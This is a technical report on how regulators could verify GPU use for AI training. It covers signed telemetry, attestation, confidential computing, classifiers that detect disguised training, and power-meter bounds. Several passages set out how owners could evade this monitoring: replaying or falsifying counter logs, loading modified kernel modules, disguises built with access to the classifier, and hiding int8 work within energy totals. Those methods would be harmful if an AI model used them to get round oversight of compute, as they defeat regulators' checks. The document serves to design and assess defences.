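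The first version of the restriction failed because Nvidia inadvertently released drivers without it, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Later versions held up better, but mining software eventually restored up to 70 percent of normal speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. Some miners used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

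In May 2022 the mining-software company NiceHash announced that it could fully unlock some of the cards (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). TechSpot reported that several outlets had tested the software and confirmed that it worked (*Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*). By May 19, people had partly or completely bypassed all three versions of the limiter (Harmer, *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, 2022).

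The limiter lasted about 15 months before it was almost completely defeated. This is a discouraging precedent for any vendor restriction that must last for years on machines whose owners want to remove it. It is weaker evidence about forged readings, because the limiter controlled how fast a card worked, not what it reported. Miners could also see at once that a method worked and share it with thousands of other owners. Someone who falsified counters to mislead a regulator would have good reason to keep the method secret, so outsiders might not learn of a success for a long time.

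### Falsifying thousands of GPUs for months

Changing one reading is easy, but an owner who wants to hide a large training run has to falsify many readings and keep them consistent with each other. At nine readings per second from each GPU, 1,000 GPUs produce about 23 billion values in 30 days. Temperature has to rise with power, after a slight lag. The energy total has to roughly match the power readings, and GPUs working on the same job should speed up and slow down at similar times.

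Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitoring individual GPUs, the cluster and the whole facility would force an adversary to evade all three layers at once. They were mainly concerned with disguised workloads, but the argument also applies to false readings if the owner does not control all of the measurements.

Data centers routinely use automation to install the same software on thousands of machines, so once an owner has a modified kernel module, installing it on each additional machine takes almost no work. An owner who replays real logs also doesn't have to invent realistic patterns.

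Replay becomes harder to sustain over months. One GPU's log contains 2,592,000 power readings in 30 days, and two genuine logs from busy GPUs would almost never match exactly, so a regulator could search for copies. An owner could alter each copy slightly, but would then have to keep the altered values consistent. The replayed logs would also have to fit with GPU failures, board replacements and power cuts that shut down whole rows of machines. For example, a log must be false if it shows a GPU doing inference while that GPU was on a repair bench.

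The owner also needs people to stay silent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it during the year and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ.

If each person who knows about a false declaration independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with five people and about 87 percent with 200. The group that falsifies the readings could be very small. But the engineers who run a large training job know that the training took place, and any of them who learn that the company declared only inference can recognize the lie without knowing how anyone changed the logs.

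These numbers could be far too high for some owners. Employees may fear prosecution, believe the work is necessary, or never see what their employer told the regulator. Their decisions are also not independent, since people often keep quiet because their colleagues do. A government running a secret military project could select staff for loyalty and punish anyone who talks, so whistleblowers would offer much less protection there than at an ordinary company.

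How hard it is to hide a violation also depends on the scale of training the rule covers. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy well over 150,000 A100s for a month at realistic speeds, so hiding it would require a long and well-organized deception. But if the rule prohibits all training, one engineer could break it by fine-tuning a small model on a single eight-GPU server over a weekend, then edit the log without anyone's help.

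## Protecting the path from counter to reader: signed firmware, attestation and authenticated readings

An ordinary counter log contains no proof that its figures came from a GPU. Nvidia's data-center GPUs can already prove to an outsider which firmware they are running, and signing readings in a similar way could prove where they came from. Nvidia does not appear to offer this, and its most secure operating mode turns the profiling counters off.

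### How secure boot and attestation work

*Secure boot* controls which firmware can start on a GPU. *Attestation* lets someone elsewhere check which firmware did start.

Both use hashes and digital signatures. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character produces a completely different hash. A *digital signature* is a number that the holder of a private key calculates from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message has not changed since the holder signed it.

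Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the process on an H100 by modifying Nvidia's open driver and intercepting its messages to the GPU. It runs roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip's fuses. Every GPU has a different one, and Nvidia issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece then checks the next.
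3. The GPU combines its secret key with hashes of its firmware to produce an *attestation key*. Different firmware would produce a different key.
4. A *verifier*, the program or service that will judge the GPU, sends it a random number called a *nonce*.
5. The GPU signs a report that contains the nonce and the hashes.
6. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia. It also asks an Nvidia service whether any of them is no longer valid.
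7. The verifier compares the hashes with a list of correct values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware release.

The signed report therefore has this form:

report = Sign(attestation key, nonce + hashes)

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old report. If the owner saved a valid report in March and loaded different firmware in April, the March report would contain the wrong nonce. Intel's verification service uses 32-byte nonces, which have 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so an owner could not prepare a report for each one in advance.

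The owner's driver supplies three of the five certificates in the chain, including the root. The verifier replaces the supplied root with its own copy, so a tampered driver can't substitute a false one.

According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. A valid report should therefore remain accurate until then, but a regulator would still have to repeat the challenge because an owner can reset a GPU at any time.

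A failed check does not prove tampering. Some Hopper GPUs fail the check after a legitimate repair that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel, because older drivers do not recognize the change. Nvidia fixed this in driver version 550.127.05.

### What Nvidia's attestation reports cover

An H100's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also contains a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the conclusions that a verifier can draw from a report, including the following:

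- the GPU's model and identifier
- its driver and firmware versions
- whether the nonce and the hashes match
- whether the certificates are valid
- whether secure boot is on
- whether debugging features are on

None of the listed conclusions is a counter value. The 64 records are also poorly suited to reporting one, because nobody can recover a count from its hash. The verifier compares most of these hashes with values that Nvidia published in advance, and a count that changed every second would almost never match.

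The word "driver" in these reports is misleading. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer is surprised that the GPU still passed attestation with a modified kernel module loaded. A reply explains that the driver measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

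This is only one developer's experience, but it fits the design, because the GPU cannot independently check the host's software. The gap is serious for a regulator because an owner who loads a modified module could pass Nvidia's GPU attestation and still report false readings.

To check the module as well, the verifier needs attestation from the host's CPU. Recent AMD and Intel server CPUs can sign a statement about the virtual machine they are running. If the virtual machine's startup files include a list of approved hashes, Linux can refuse to load a module whose hash is not on the list.

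### Confidential computing and the missing counters

Nvidia designed attestation mainly for *confidential computing*, which lets customers run programs in a data center without trusting its owner. The programs run in a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host's administrator cannot read it. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the data they exchange. Both sides also count the messages, so the GPU rejects an old message that someone resends.

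With confidential computing on, the GPU also hides most of its registers from the host. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. About 333,000 of them returned something other than zero or an error with confidential computing off, but only 1,042 did with it on. An owner who tried to bypass the driver and read the counters directly would therefore find very little.

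Nvidia turns off the profiling counters in full confidential mode because, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. The same concern led to the 2019 restriction, but here an administrator cannot lift the ban without leaving the mode. The mode otherwise seems close to what a regulator needs, because the host could not change a reading on its way from the firmware to the virtual machine.

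Nvidia offers a development mode, CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption and makes the counters available. However, a GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025). Developers can tune a program in CC-DevTools and then run it in the full mode, but a regulator would need the counters and a successful attestation at the same time.

Nvidia's documents are also inconsistent about how well the development mode works. In its notes for Nsight Compute, Nvidia states that the tool does not support profiling in any confidential computing mode. The counters may still work with other software in CC-DevTools, but this is too uncertain to base an inspection system on. Protected PCIe, a related mode that gives eight Hopper GPUs to one virtual machine, does not support Nvidia's profiling tools either.

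The mode that best protects the path from counter to reader also removes the most informative readings. Customers want those readings removed because their provider could use them to learn about the customers' models, but a regulator wants some of the same information to reach an outsider.

A compromise seems possible in which firmware releases only an hourly total of tensor-core activity and keeps the details private. A regulator might need only that total, whereas the 2018 attacks relied on frequent readings. The total would reveal how much computing a customer did, but much less about how the customer's model works. Nvidia would have to build this feature, and perhaps change the hardware that turns the counters off.

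Management telemetry may already avoid the conflict. The ban applies to the counters that developer tools use, but NVML, which provides management telemetry, still runs inside a confidential virtual machine and fetches the attestation report there. It is therefore useful to know how much a regulator could learn from management telemetry alone.

### Recognizing training from nine ordinary readings

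The best evidence on this question comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who ran 162 workloads a total of 1,404 times on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours and produced 445,310 samples, each with nine NVML readings. Of the runs, 867 were training, including 421 disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

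Their classifier is a *random forest*, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It calculates 166 statistics from each 30 seconds of readings, such as the average power, the trend in memory use and the strength of any repeating pattern.

The patterns matter because the amount of activity alone cannot identify training. In a separate test on an H100, Rahman and Tajdari compared how much arithmetic different workloads did per byte of data moved. Of 286 configurations that were not training, 101 fell within the range typical of training. The part of the classifier that separates training from inference therefore uses changes in the readings over time rather than absolute levels of power and memory use.

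They developed the classifier in five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, tested them, and then retrained the classifier with the disguised runs included. The original classifier, which had seen only ordinary workloads, caught some of the first disguises as little as 6 percent of the time. After retraining, it caught every disguise it had already seen. The more important results concern workloads that were missing from its training data:

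| What the classifier had not seen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The particular run, from the whole collection | 98.2% |
| An ordinary workload | 97.6% on average |
| The GPU model | At least 99.4% |
| A type of disguise designed without inside knowledge | 95.2% on average |
| A type of disguise designed with access to the previous classifier | 43% or 87%, depending on the type |

The headline figure of 98.2 percent comes from a fairly easy test, because runs of the same program could appear in both the training data and the test data, although no single run was split between them. The results for unseen disguises better indicate how the classifier would perform against a determined evader, and the last row gives a regulator good reason to keep its classifier secret.

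False alarms could also be a problem. The classifier wrongly identified 3.06 percent of the other work as training. If that rate applied to every 30-second period, a GPU that ran only inference would trigger

2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88 false alarms a day.

A regulator could reduce this number by investigating only when most of an hour's readings look like training. This would work well if the errors were random, but one unusual inference program could look like training all day. The study also did not include busy services that answer many users at once.

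The tests also covered only single servers with up to eight GPUs, whereas large training runs use thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the GPUs have to exchange so much data. This is plausible, since they detected disguised training on several GPUs more reliably than on one. They didn't test disguises that used custom low-level GPU code.

By comparison, WAVE's overhead would make a one-hour job take 13 to 54 hours. WAVE read 24 profiling counters and identified types of inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. That is a different task, so the accuracy figures are not directly comparable.

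Using profiling counters does not have to slow a GPU this much. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that samples only a small fraction of the routines a GPU runs and avoids measurements that require running a routine again. The paper reports an average slowdown of 0.045 percent. The advantage of Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore lies less in speed than in access, because it needs no profiling permission and no reservation of the counters.

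Rahman and Tajdari assume throughout that the readings are genuine, so their results apply fairly directly to a cloud provider monitoring a tenant, but not to a regulator monitoring a GPU owner.

### The three protections Rahman and Tajdari require

To use the classifier against a dishonest owner, Rahman and Tajdari require three additions.

The monitor must get its readings from a source that the GPU's owner cannot change. This could be a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware, or a path through firmware that secure boot has verified. Either would keep an ordinary kernel module from altering the readings.

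**Signed telemetry.** The GPU must sign the readings with a key that comes from its hardware, and tie each signature to a fresh nonce. A signed reading could look like this:

reading = Sign(GPU's key, nonce + GPU identifier + time + nine values)

The regulator must be able to check the monitoring program, including the classifier and the code that prepares its data. Otherwise the owner could install a version that labels everything as inference.

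A regulator could send every GPU in a cluster a new nonce once a minute, and each GPU would return a signed batch of its last 60 samples. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs would send 1.44 million batches a day, which an ordinary server could check. If the owner edited a value, the signature check would fail. If the owner resent an old batch, it would have the wrong nonce, and a batch from another GPU would have the wrong identifier and key. The owner could still send nothing, but the regulator would know which minutes were missing.

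A fresh nonce shows only that the GPU signed the batch recently. The samples inside could be older, so the firmware would also have to record them itself and timestamp them using a clock the owner could not change.

For profiling counters, the firmware would also have to read each counter's configuration from the hardware and sign it, because the host could supply a false description.

The regulator would also have to decide where to run the classifier. If the owner sends all the signed samples to the regulator, the regulator can run the classifier on its own computers and doesn't need to verify software at the owner's site, but it receives a second-by-second record of the owner's business. If the classifier runs at the owner's site and sends only its conclusions, the owner keeps more privacy but might be able to study the classifier and design a better disguise. Running it there in a confidential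 virtual machine could help with both problems, since the owner could not easily read or change it.

Parts of all three protections exist:

| Protection | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant read path | Signed firmware, and an encrypted connection to a confidential virtual machine | Protection against whoever controls that virtual machine |
| Signed telemetry | A key in each GPU that signs attestation reports | Signatures on readings |
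| Verified monitoring software | Attestation of virtual machines and containers | A monitor that regulators and owners have agreed to use |

The missing part of the first row matters because an AI company with its own data center controls both the host and the virtual machines. It could load a modified kernel module inside a confidential virtual machine and falsify the readings there. Confidential computing protects a tenant from the machine's owner, but a regulator needs additional protection against false readings from either one.

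A regulator could avoid this problem by approving a complete virtual machine for the company to run its AI work in, with an unmodified kernel module and a monitor that the company's staff cannot change. The CPU would attest to the virtual machine, the GPU would attest to its firmware, and the monitor would sign the readings. Nobody appears to have demonstrated such a system, but many of its parts are commercial products. Nvidia's *Release Notes* announce that a design for running attestable GPU containers is generally available. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) proposes a common format for attestation results that cover an Intel virtual machine and its Nvidia GPU together.

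The encrypted connection would also need some improvement. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves most of the accompanying data readable. They warn that a hostile host could change this data to make the system skip, repeat or reorder commands. A host could perhaps use this to interrupt monitoring, though forging an encrypted reading would be much harder. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

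Monfared and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that even high-end chips such as the H100 had no built-in sealed logging, in which a GPU signs and stores its own readings.

### Hardware proposals beyond signed readings

Governments could also ask chip makers to build new functions for oversight. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss several proposals, drawing on a workshop in August 2024 with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy:

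| Proposal | What the hardware would do |
|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Report facts such as how much computation a developer used, or which data |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | Show which chips are connected, and perhaps limit how many can work together |
| Location verification | Report where a chip is |
| Offline licensing | Stop a chip from working without a valid license |

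The first proposal, a verifiable training report, is the closest to a signed counter reading. A signed reading would show that a GPU was busy in a way that resembles training, and the report could also show which data or training methods the developer used.

Signed readings from each GPU can be genuine without showing which GPUs worked on the same model. This matters for a rule such as the former US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which applies to one training run that may involve many thousands of GPUs. Verifying the cluster would help because a reliable record of the connections between GPUs would help a regulator add up the readings from the same run.

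Offline licensing is a much stronger measure, because it would let someone disable the chips. If an owner withheld readings, a regulator with a licensing system could decline to renew the license, whereas a regulator that only collects signed readings would have to investigate.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss components that such systems might need, including secure meters, protected memory, real-time clocks and *monotonic counters*, which can only go up. If a GPU put the next number from a monotonic counter in every signed batch, a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing batch, even if the regulator had been offline when it was sent.

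They present these proposals as subjects for further research. Changes to chips take a long time to reach commercial production, so they want engineers to develop the options before governments decide whether to use them. Even then, chips already sold would usually lack the new function. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings, by contrast, are available on Nvidia GPUs from the Pascal generation onward, and Nvidia might be able to add signatures to some existing models through new firmware.

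### Physical attacks

Nvidia designed confidential computing to resist software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device that records traffic between the CPU and GPU. The design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, whose provider has a reputation to lose and little reason to take chips apart. But a government hiding a military project would own the building and could spend months attacking the chips in a laboratory.

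Monfared and colleagues cite a practical, low-cost break of Nvidia's confidential computing and a series of attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. The CPU attacks matter because the GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine that uses it. An attacker who takes control of that virtual machine can change readings after the GPU has sent them safely.

If the GPU signed the readings itself, an owner who broke into the virtual machine would still need the signing key to forge them. Every GPU has its own key, so stealing one would let the owner forge readings for only that GPU. If a laboratory needed a day to extract each key, it would need almost three years for 1,000 GPUs. A flaw in the firmware would be more dangerous, because an owner could exploit it on every GPU of the same model.

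An owner could also falsify power and temperature readings without modifying the chip, by tampering with the physical signals or the sensors that measure them. Genuine firmware would then sign the incorrect values. A regulator could look for this by comparing the signed readings with measurements taken outside the GPU.

### Trust in Nvidia

A regulator that relied on attestation would depend on Nvidia at almost every step. The company puts the keys in the chips, signs the firmware, publishes the correct hashes and decides which certificates remain valid. Nvidia also runs a remote service that checks GPU reports and issues signed results. Intel's verification service can pass GPU evidence on to Nvidia's, so a result from Intel is not necessarily an independent check.

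A regulator can run a verifier on its own computers, but it would still depend on Nvidia for certificates and reference values. Gu and colleagues had to infer parts of the process because the firmware is closed. Nobody outside Nvidia can easily confirm that the firmware reports a counter correctly, even when its signature is valid.

The US government might accept this, since it can inspect an American company or penalize it for lying. China would find it harder to accept in a treaty, since the US government might pressure Nvidia to sign special firmware. China would have similar doubts about American owners' readings, and the United States would probably reject a meter that a Chinese company controlled. Publishing the firmware's source code would help if inspectors could also confirm that the firmware on the chips was built from it.

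### Owners' objections to a meter they do not control

Honest owners also have reasons to object. O'Gara and colleagues warn that poorly designed mechanisms could reveal trade secrets or increase government surveillance, and they also cite cost and disruption to operations. If a data center had to stop work whenever a GPU failed attestation, it could lose a lot of money over a legitimate memory repair.

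Another objection is that vendors could use these mechanisms to monitor their customers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies could enforce their terms of service this way, for example by detecting customers who train AI on cheaper gaming chips. This would give Nvidia a reason to build the mechanisms but customers a reason to oppose them, because Nvidia could learn how they use its chips and adjust its prices or restrictions.

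Penrose, which some of its authors developed at Nvidia, offers a partial answer. It collects profiling counters from users who agree to take part, so that chip designers can see how people use GPUs in practice. Each user's computer encrypts its counts in a way that lets a server add them without reading them:

Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*)

If one GPU reports 40 and another reports 50, the server can produce an encrypted 90 without learning either number. The chip designer then decrypts only the total. In a simulation of 100,000 GPUs, one server was enough, and the system covered more than 99 percent of applications within eight hours.

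Penrose encrypts users' counts to protect their privacy, but the encryption does not show that the counts are true. Everyone encrypts with the same public key, so anyone could encrypt an invented number. The system also sends the data through the Tor anonymity network to hide where it came from. A few false counts would do little harm in a large survey, but a regulator needs to know which GPU produced each reading.

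The two approaches could work together. A GPU could sign its encrypted count, and a server could confirm the source without seeing the value. The regulator would then decrypt only the total for a company or a data center. A total might be enough for a rule about the amount of computation, and it would reveal much less about the owner's work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could not use it to tell training from inference, however, because the classifier needs second-by-second readings from each GPU.

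## Checking readings against measurements the owner does not control

Without signed readings, an inspector can still check a counter log against measurements the owner's software does not produce, such as the electricity a GPU draws or the time it takes to finish a set task. If the log shows a GPU was idle at 2 p.m. but the inspector's meter on its power cable showed 500 watts, the log is probably false or incomplete. The inspector can conclude this without knowing who changed the log or how.

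Checking a log against a calculation is easier than checking it against an independent measurement, but it provides weaker evidence. *TokenJoule* (2026) describes a method that predicts a GPU's memory traffic and matrix arithmetic from a description of the AI model it runs. Across 151 runs, the predictions differed from Nvidia's profiling counters by an average of 3.3 percent on the A100 and 6.6 percent on the H100. An inspector could use such predictions to catch careless falsification, but an owner who made the same predictions could write them into the log.

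### How accurate NVML's power and energy readings are

A gap between a log and a meter is suspicious only if it exceeds their normal errors. Nvidia's documentation gives the error in a power reading as plus or minus 5 watts. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, studied more than 70 GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter. They found an error of roughly 5 percent, which is 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700 watts. Each card's readings rose almost exactly in proportion to its true power, so an inspector could probably measure a card's error once and correct for it.

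The sensor's timing can cause larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the basic power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but covers only 25 of them. When the researchers ran an A100 under a load that switched between high and low power every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. They reduced this to below 5 percent by adding short pauses so that the sensor measured different parts of the load. Over a month of ordinary work, most of the timing error should average out.

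The accuracy of the energy total is less certain. Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy figure for the A100 and assumed 5 percent. Some cards also lack the counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that its authors' data-center cards had it but their workstation and consumer cards did not.

An outside meter often measures more than the GPU. At a server's power inlet, it also records the electricity used by processors, memory, fans and power conversion. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) attributed about 27 percent of server power on one cluster to parts that do no computing. That share varies with the workload, so an inspector can't subtract a fixed amount. When *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used NVML's GPU energy readings to predict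 a whole system's energy, the average error was between 28.5 and 44.2 percent, depending on the AI model.

The inspector also needs an accurate meter that doesn't belong to the owner. The sensors built into a rack's power supplies are the owner's, and according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), they tend to overstate the rack's true power. A calibrated laboratory meter is far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used one on a server with four H100s, and its error was 0.07 percent of the reading plus 0.04 percent of the measuring range. With a meter like that, the main difficulty is working out how much of the electricity went to the GPUs.

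### How much computation 1,000 kilowatt-hours allows

Every operation uses some energy, so an energy total limits how much computation could have taken place. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in fp16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. Its power limit is 400 watts, or 400 joules per second. At that setting it performs at most

312 trillion / 400 = 0.78 trillion operations per joule.

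A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so 1,000 kWh allows

1,000 × 3.6 million × 0.78 trillion ≈ 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

To compare this with a declaration, the inspector must estimate how much computation the declared work required. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) gives the usual formula for training a language model, which is about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), plus a term for the model's attention mechanism. If that term is left out, 1,000 kWh is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 67 billion tokens.

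Suppose the owner declares that it trained this model on 100 billion tokens and reports 1,000 kWh. The declared work requires

6 × 7 billion × 100 billion = 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which would take about 1,500 kWh at 0.78 trillion operations per joule. A 5 percent meter error can't explain the difference. The energy record may be incomplete, perhaps because a driver reload restarted the total. The owner may have exaggerated the declared work to account for GPU time that went to something else. Or the GPUs may have worked more efficiently than the calculation assumes.

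### Why lower clock speeds loosen the limit

The energy a circuit uses each time it switches is proportional to the square of its voltage, so a 10 percent reduction in voltage cuts that energy by 19 percent. A GPU needs less voltage at a lower clock speed, so each operation can use less energy.

If an owner reduces an A100's clock from its maximum of 1.41 billion cycles per second to 1.05 billion, its peak rate falls in proportion, to about 232 trillion operations per second. If its power falls to 250 watts, a figure chosen for illustration, it performs 0.93 trillion operations per joule. The same 1,000 kWh then allows 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The work takes longer, but an owner who wants to hide computation might accept that.

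Liu, Mo and colleagues explain in *Joule is FLOP* (2026) that voltage rises most steeply near a modern GPU's top speed, so the first reductions in clock speed save the most energy. As the clock slows further, efficiency eventually falls again, because the GPU draws some power regardless of clock speed and takes longer to finish its work. Afzal and colleagues found that the best speed depends on both the GPU and the program. In *GreenLLM* (2025), a GPU with a top speed of 1.41 GHz used the least energy to process prompts at about 0.95 to 1.05 GHz.

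Software can also improve efficiency. Liu and colleagues rewrote a matrix multiplication for Nvidia's B200 so that it used 5.6 percent less energy than the best version in Nvidia's own library. The data and the number format matter even more. Several measurements on the A100 imply higher limits than the simple calculation, even near its top clock speed:

| Basis for the limit | Energy per operation, in trillionths of a joule | Most operations from 1,000 kWh |
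|---|---|---|
| Peak fp16 rate at 400 watts | 1.28 | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| Cheapest fp16 multiplication that Kimpson and colleagues measured | 1.10 | 3.3 × 10²¹ |
| Cheapest multiplication they measured in int8, an 8-bit integer format | 0.786 | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| fp16 arithmetic alone, in *TokenJoule* | 0.70 | 5.1 × 10²¹ |

The second and third rows overstate how much computation a cheater could do with a given amount of energy, because the GPU was multiplying zeros. Multiplying realistic data in fp16 used nearly twice as much energy. The last row leaves out the energy needed to move data, so an inspector who wants a cautious limit could start from that row and add a margin for lower voltages.

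The declaration of 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the owner lied. The owner could support its explanation by running the program in front of the inspector at the clock speed it claims to have used.

This kind of limit is more useful for very large training runs. At 0.78 trillion operations per joule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 36 million kWh. Even at the figure in the last row, it would still use about 19 million kWh. If a reliable meter showed that a site with only A100s had used 5 million kWh, the inspector could be confident that no run of that size had taken place there, whatever the counter logs contained. Newer chips perform more operations per joule, so the inspector also needs an accurate list of the chips on the site.

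### Why a low declaration proves little

Suppose the owner instead declares 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and reports the same 1,000 kWh. The declaration is less than a fifth of the simple limit, but an honest owner could easily submit it, because most programs run GPUs far below peak efficiency.

Enskat and Wiesner measured almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. When each training step processed 128 examples, the GPUs ran at 28 to 44 percent of their peak rates. With one example per step, they ran at less than 1.3 percent but still drew about 60 percent as much power. The larger steps therefore did at least 13 times as much computation per joule.

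An inefficient program could use the same amount of electricity as an efficient one with a hidden job running beside it. In this example, another 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP could go undeclared even under the simple limit. To reduce that amount, the inspector has to find out how much energy the declared program needs.

### How much work an owner could hide from a power meter

In an October 2026 study, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much computation an owner could hide without the energy total looking suspicious. They assume that the inspector has a perfect power meter and knows that the declared work ran in fp16. The owner controls everything else, including the data and the number format of any hidden work.

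An owner can hide extra work by running the declared program on data that takes little energy to process, such as zeros. The inspector has to allow for data that takes more, so the owner can use the difference for the hidden work. Uncertainty about the GPU's idle power, which the researchers put at 41 watts, adds to that difference. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

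Let *h* be the declared work as a fraction of the most fp16 work the GPU could do in the period. The hidden work, measured on the same scale, cannot exceed either of these limits:

energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

Here 1.10 and 2.19 are the lowest and highest energy per declared operation, and 0.51 is the lowest energy per hidden int8 operation, all in trillionths of a joule. The 0.26 comes from the uncertainty in idle power. The time limit includes a factor of 2 because the A100's peak int8 rate is twice its peak fp16 rate.

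Declaring more work raises the energy limit but lowers the time limit. Both limits equal 1.16 at about *h* = 0.42. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the most fp16 work the GPU could have done during the period.

That worst case assumes the owner achieves every saving at once, which may be impossible, so the researchers also built a working deception. An honest run performed the declared work on data that takes more energy to process, then sat idle. A cheating run performed the same number of declared operations on data that takes less energy and used the difference for hidden int8 work. The cheating run's energy use stayed within the honest run's normal variation, while the hidden work equaled 41 percent of the GPU's fp16 capacity. The most work an owner could hide from this kind of inspection therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 times that capacity.

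More knowledge or stronger assumptions would reduce the upper bound. Each row below also includes the conditions above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in fp16 | 1.16 |
| Its energy cost, from running it again at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two AI workloads the researchers tested | 0.071 |
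| The GPU's idle power was that of a GPU already in use | 0.059 |

An inspector could not achieve the 0.059 bound in the last row today, because nobody has deployed a reliable way to observe the clock speed from outside. Without one, rerunning the declared work leaves the bound at about 1. The third row also assumes that hidden work does not use less demanding kinds of computation. Assuming that hidden work must run in fp16 is more reasonable for a rule about training large models, and it reduces the first bound from 1.16 to 0.66.

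The experiments tested only A100s, one at a time, under laboratory conditions, and measured energy with NVML's counter. A meter on the power supply would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would probably widen the bounds. However, the successful deception used operations that need unusually little energy, so an owner hiding useful training could probably hide a smaller fraction than 0.41. As a rough guide, 41 percent of the fp16 capacity of 1,000 A100s over 30 days is about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.3 percent of a run of 10²⁶.

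### Recognizing declared work from its electric current

An energy total also omits moment-to-moment changes in power, which contain information about the kind of work a GPU is doing. Kimpson recorded those changes with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in its current without an electrical connection. The coil was on the power cable of one H200 and took about 200,000 readings per second. The recordings cover 62 runs and total 23.4 hours.

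Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned from examples of training, but this monitor learns only from permitted work. It works as follows:

1. The owner declares what the GPU will do. Here that was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.
2. The inspector records these activities, and a model learns their patterns from five-second windows.
3. The inspector makes separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold. Kimpson set it so that 5 percent of these windows looked unusual enough to exceed it.
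4. The monitor then checks new windows and raises an alarm when three out of five in a row exceed the threshold.

The model flagged every window in which training ran beside inference, and at least 99.9 percent of windows in which training was disguised in other ways, such as by changing its timing or lowering the power limit. Recordings from a separate test day contained 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds.

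The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few to estimate a rate, but at one every 8.8 hours, a site with 1,000 monitored GPUs would have about 2,700 false alarms a day. The GPU was generating answers for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during that period, but it was so short that the true rate during such work could be as high as 6.3 per hour.

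Gaps in the inspector's recordings can make the monitor raise false alarms or miss the activity it should detect. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of both the recordings the monitor learned from and those that set its alarm threshold, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. When idle time was missing from the learning recordings but present in the threshold recordings, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also stayed quiet during permitted work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

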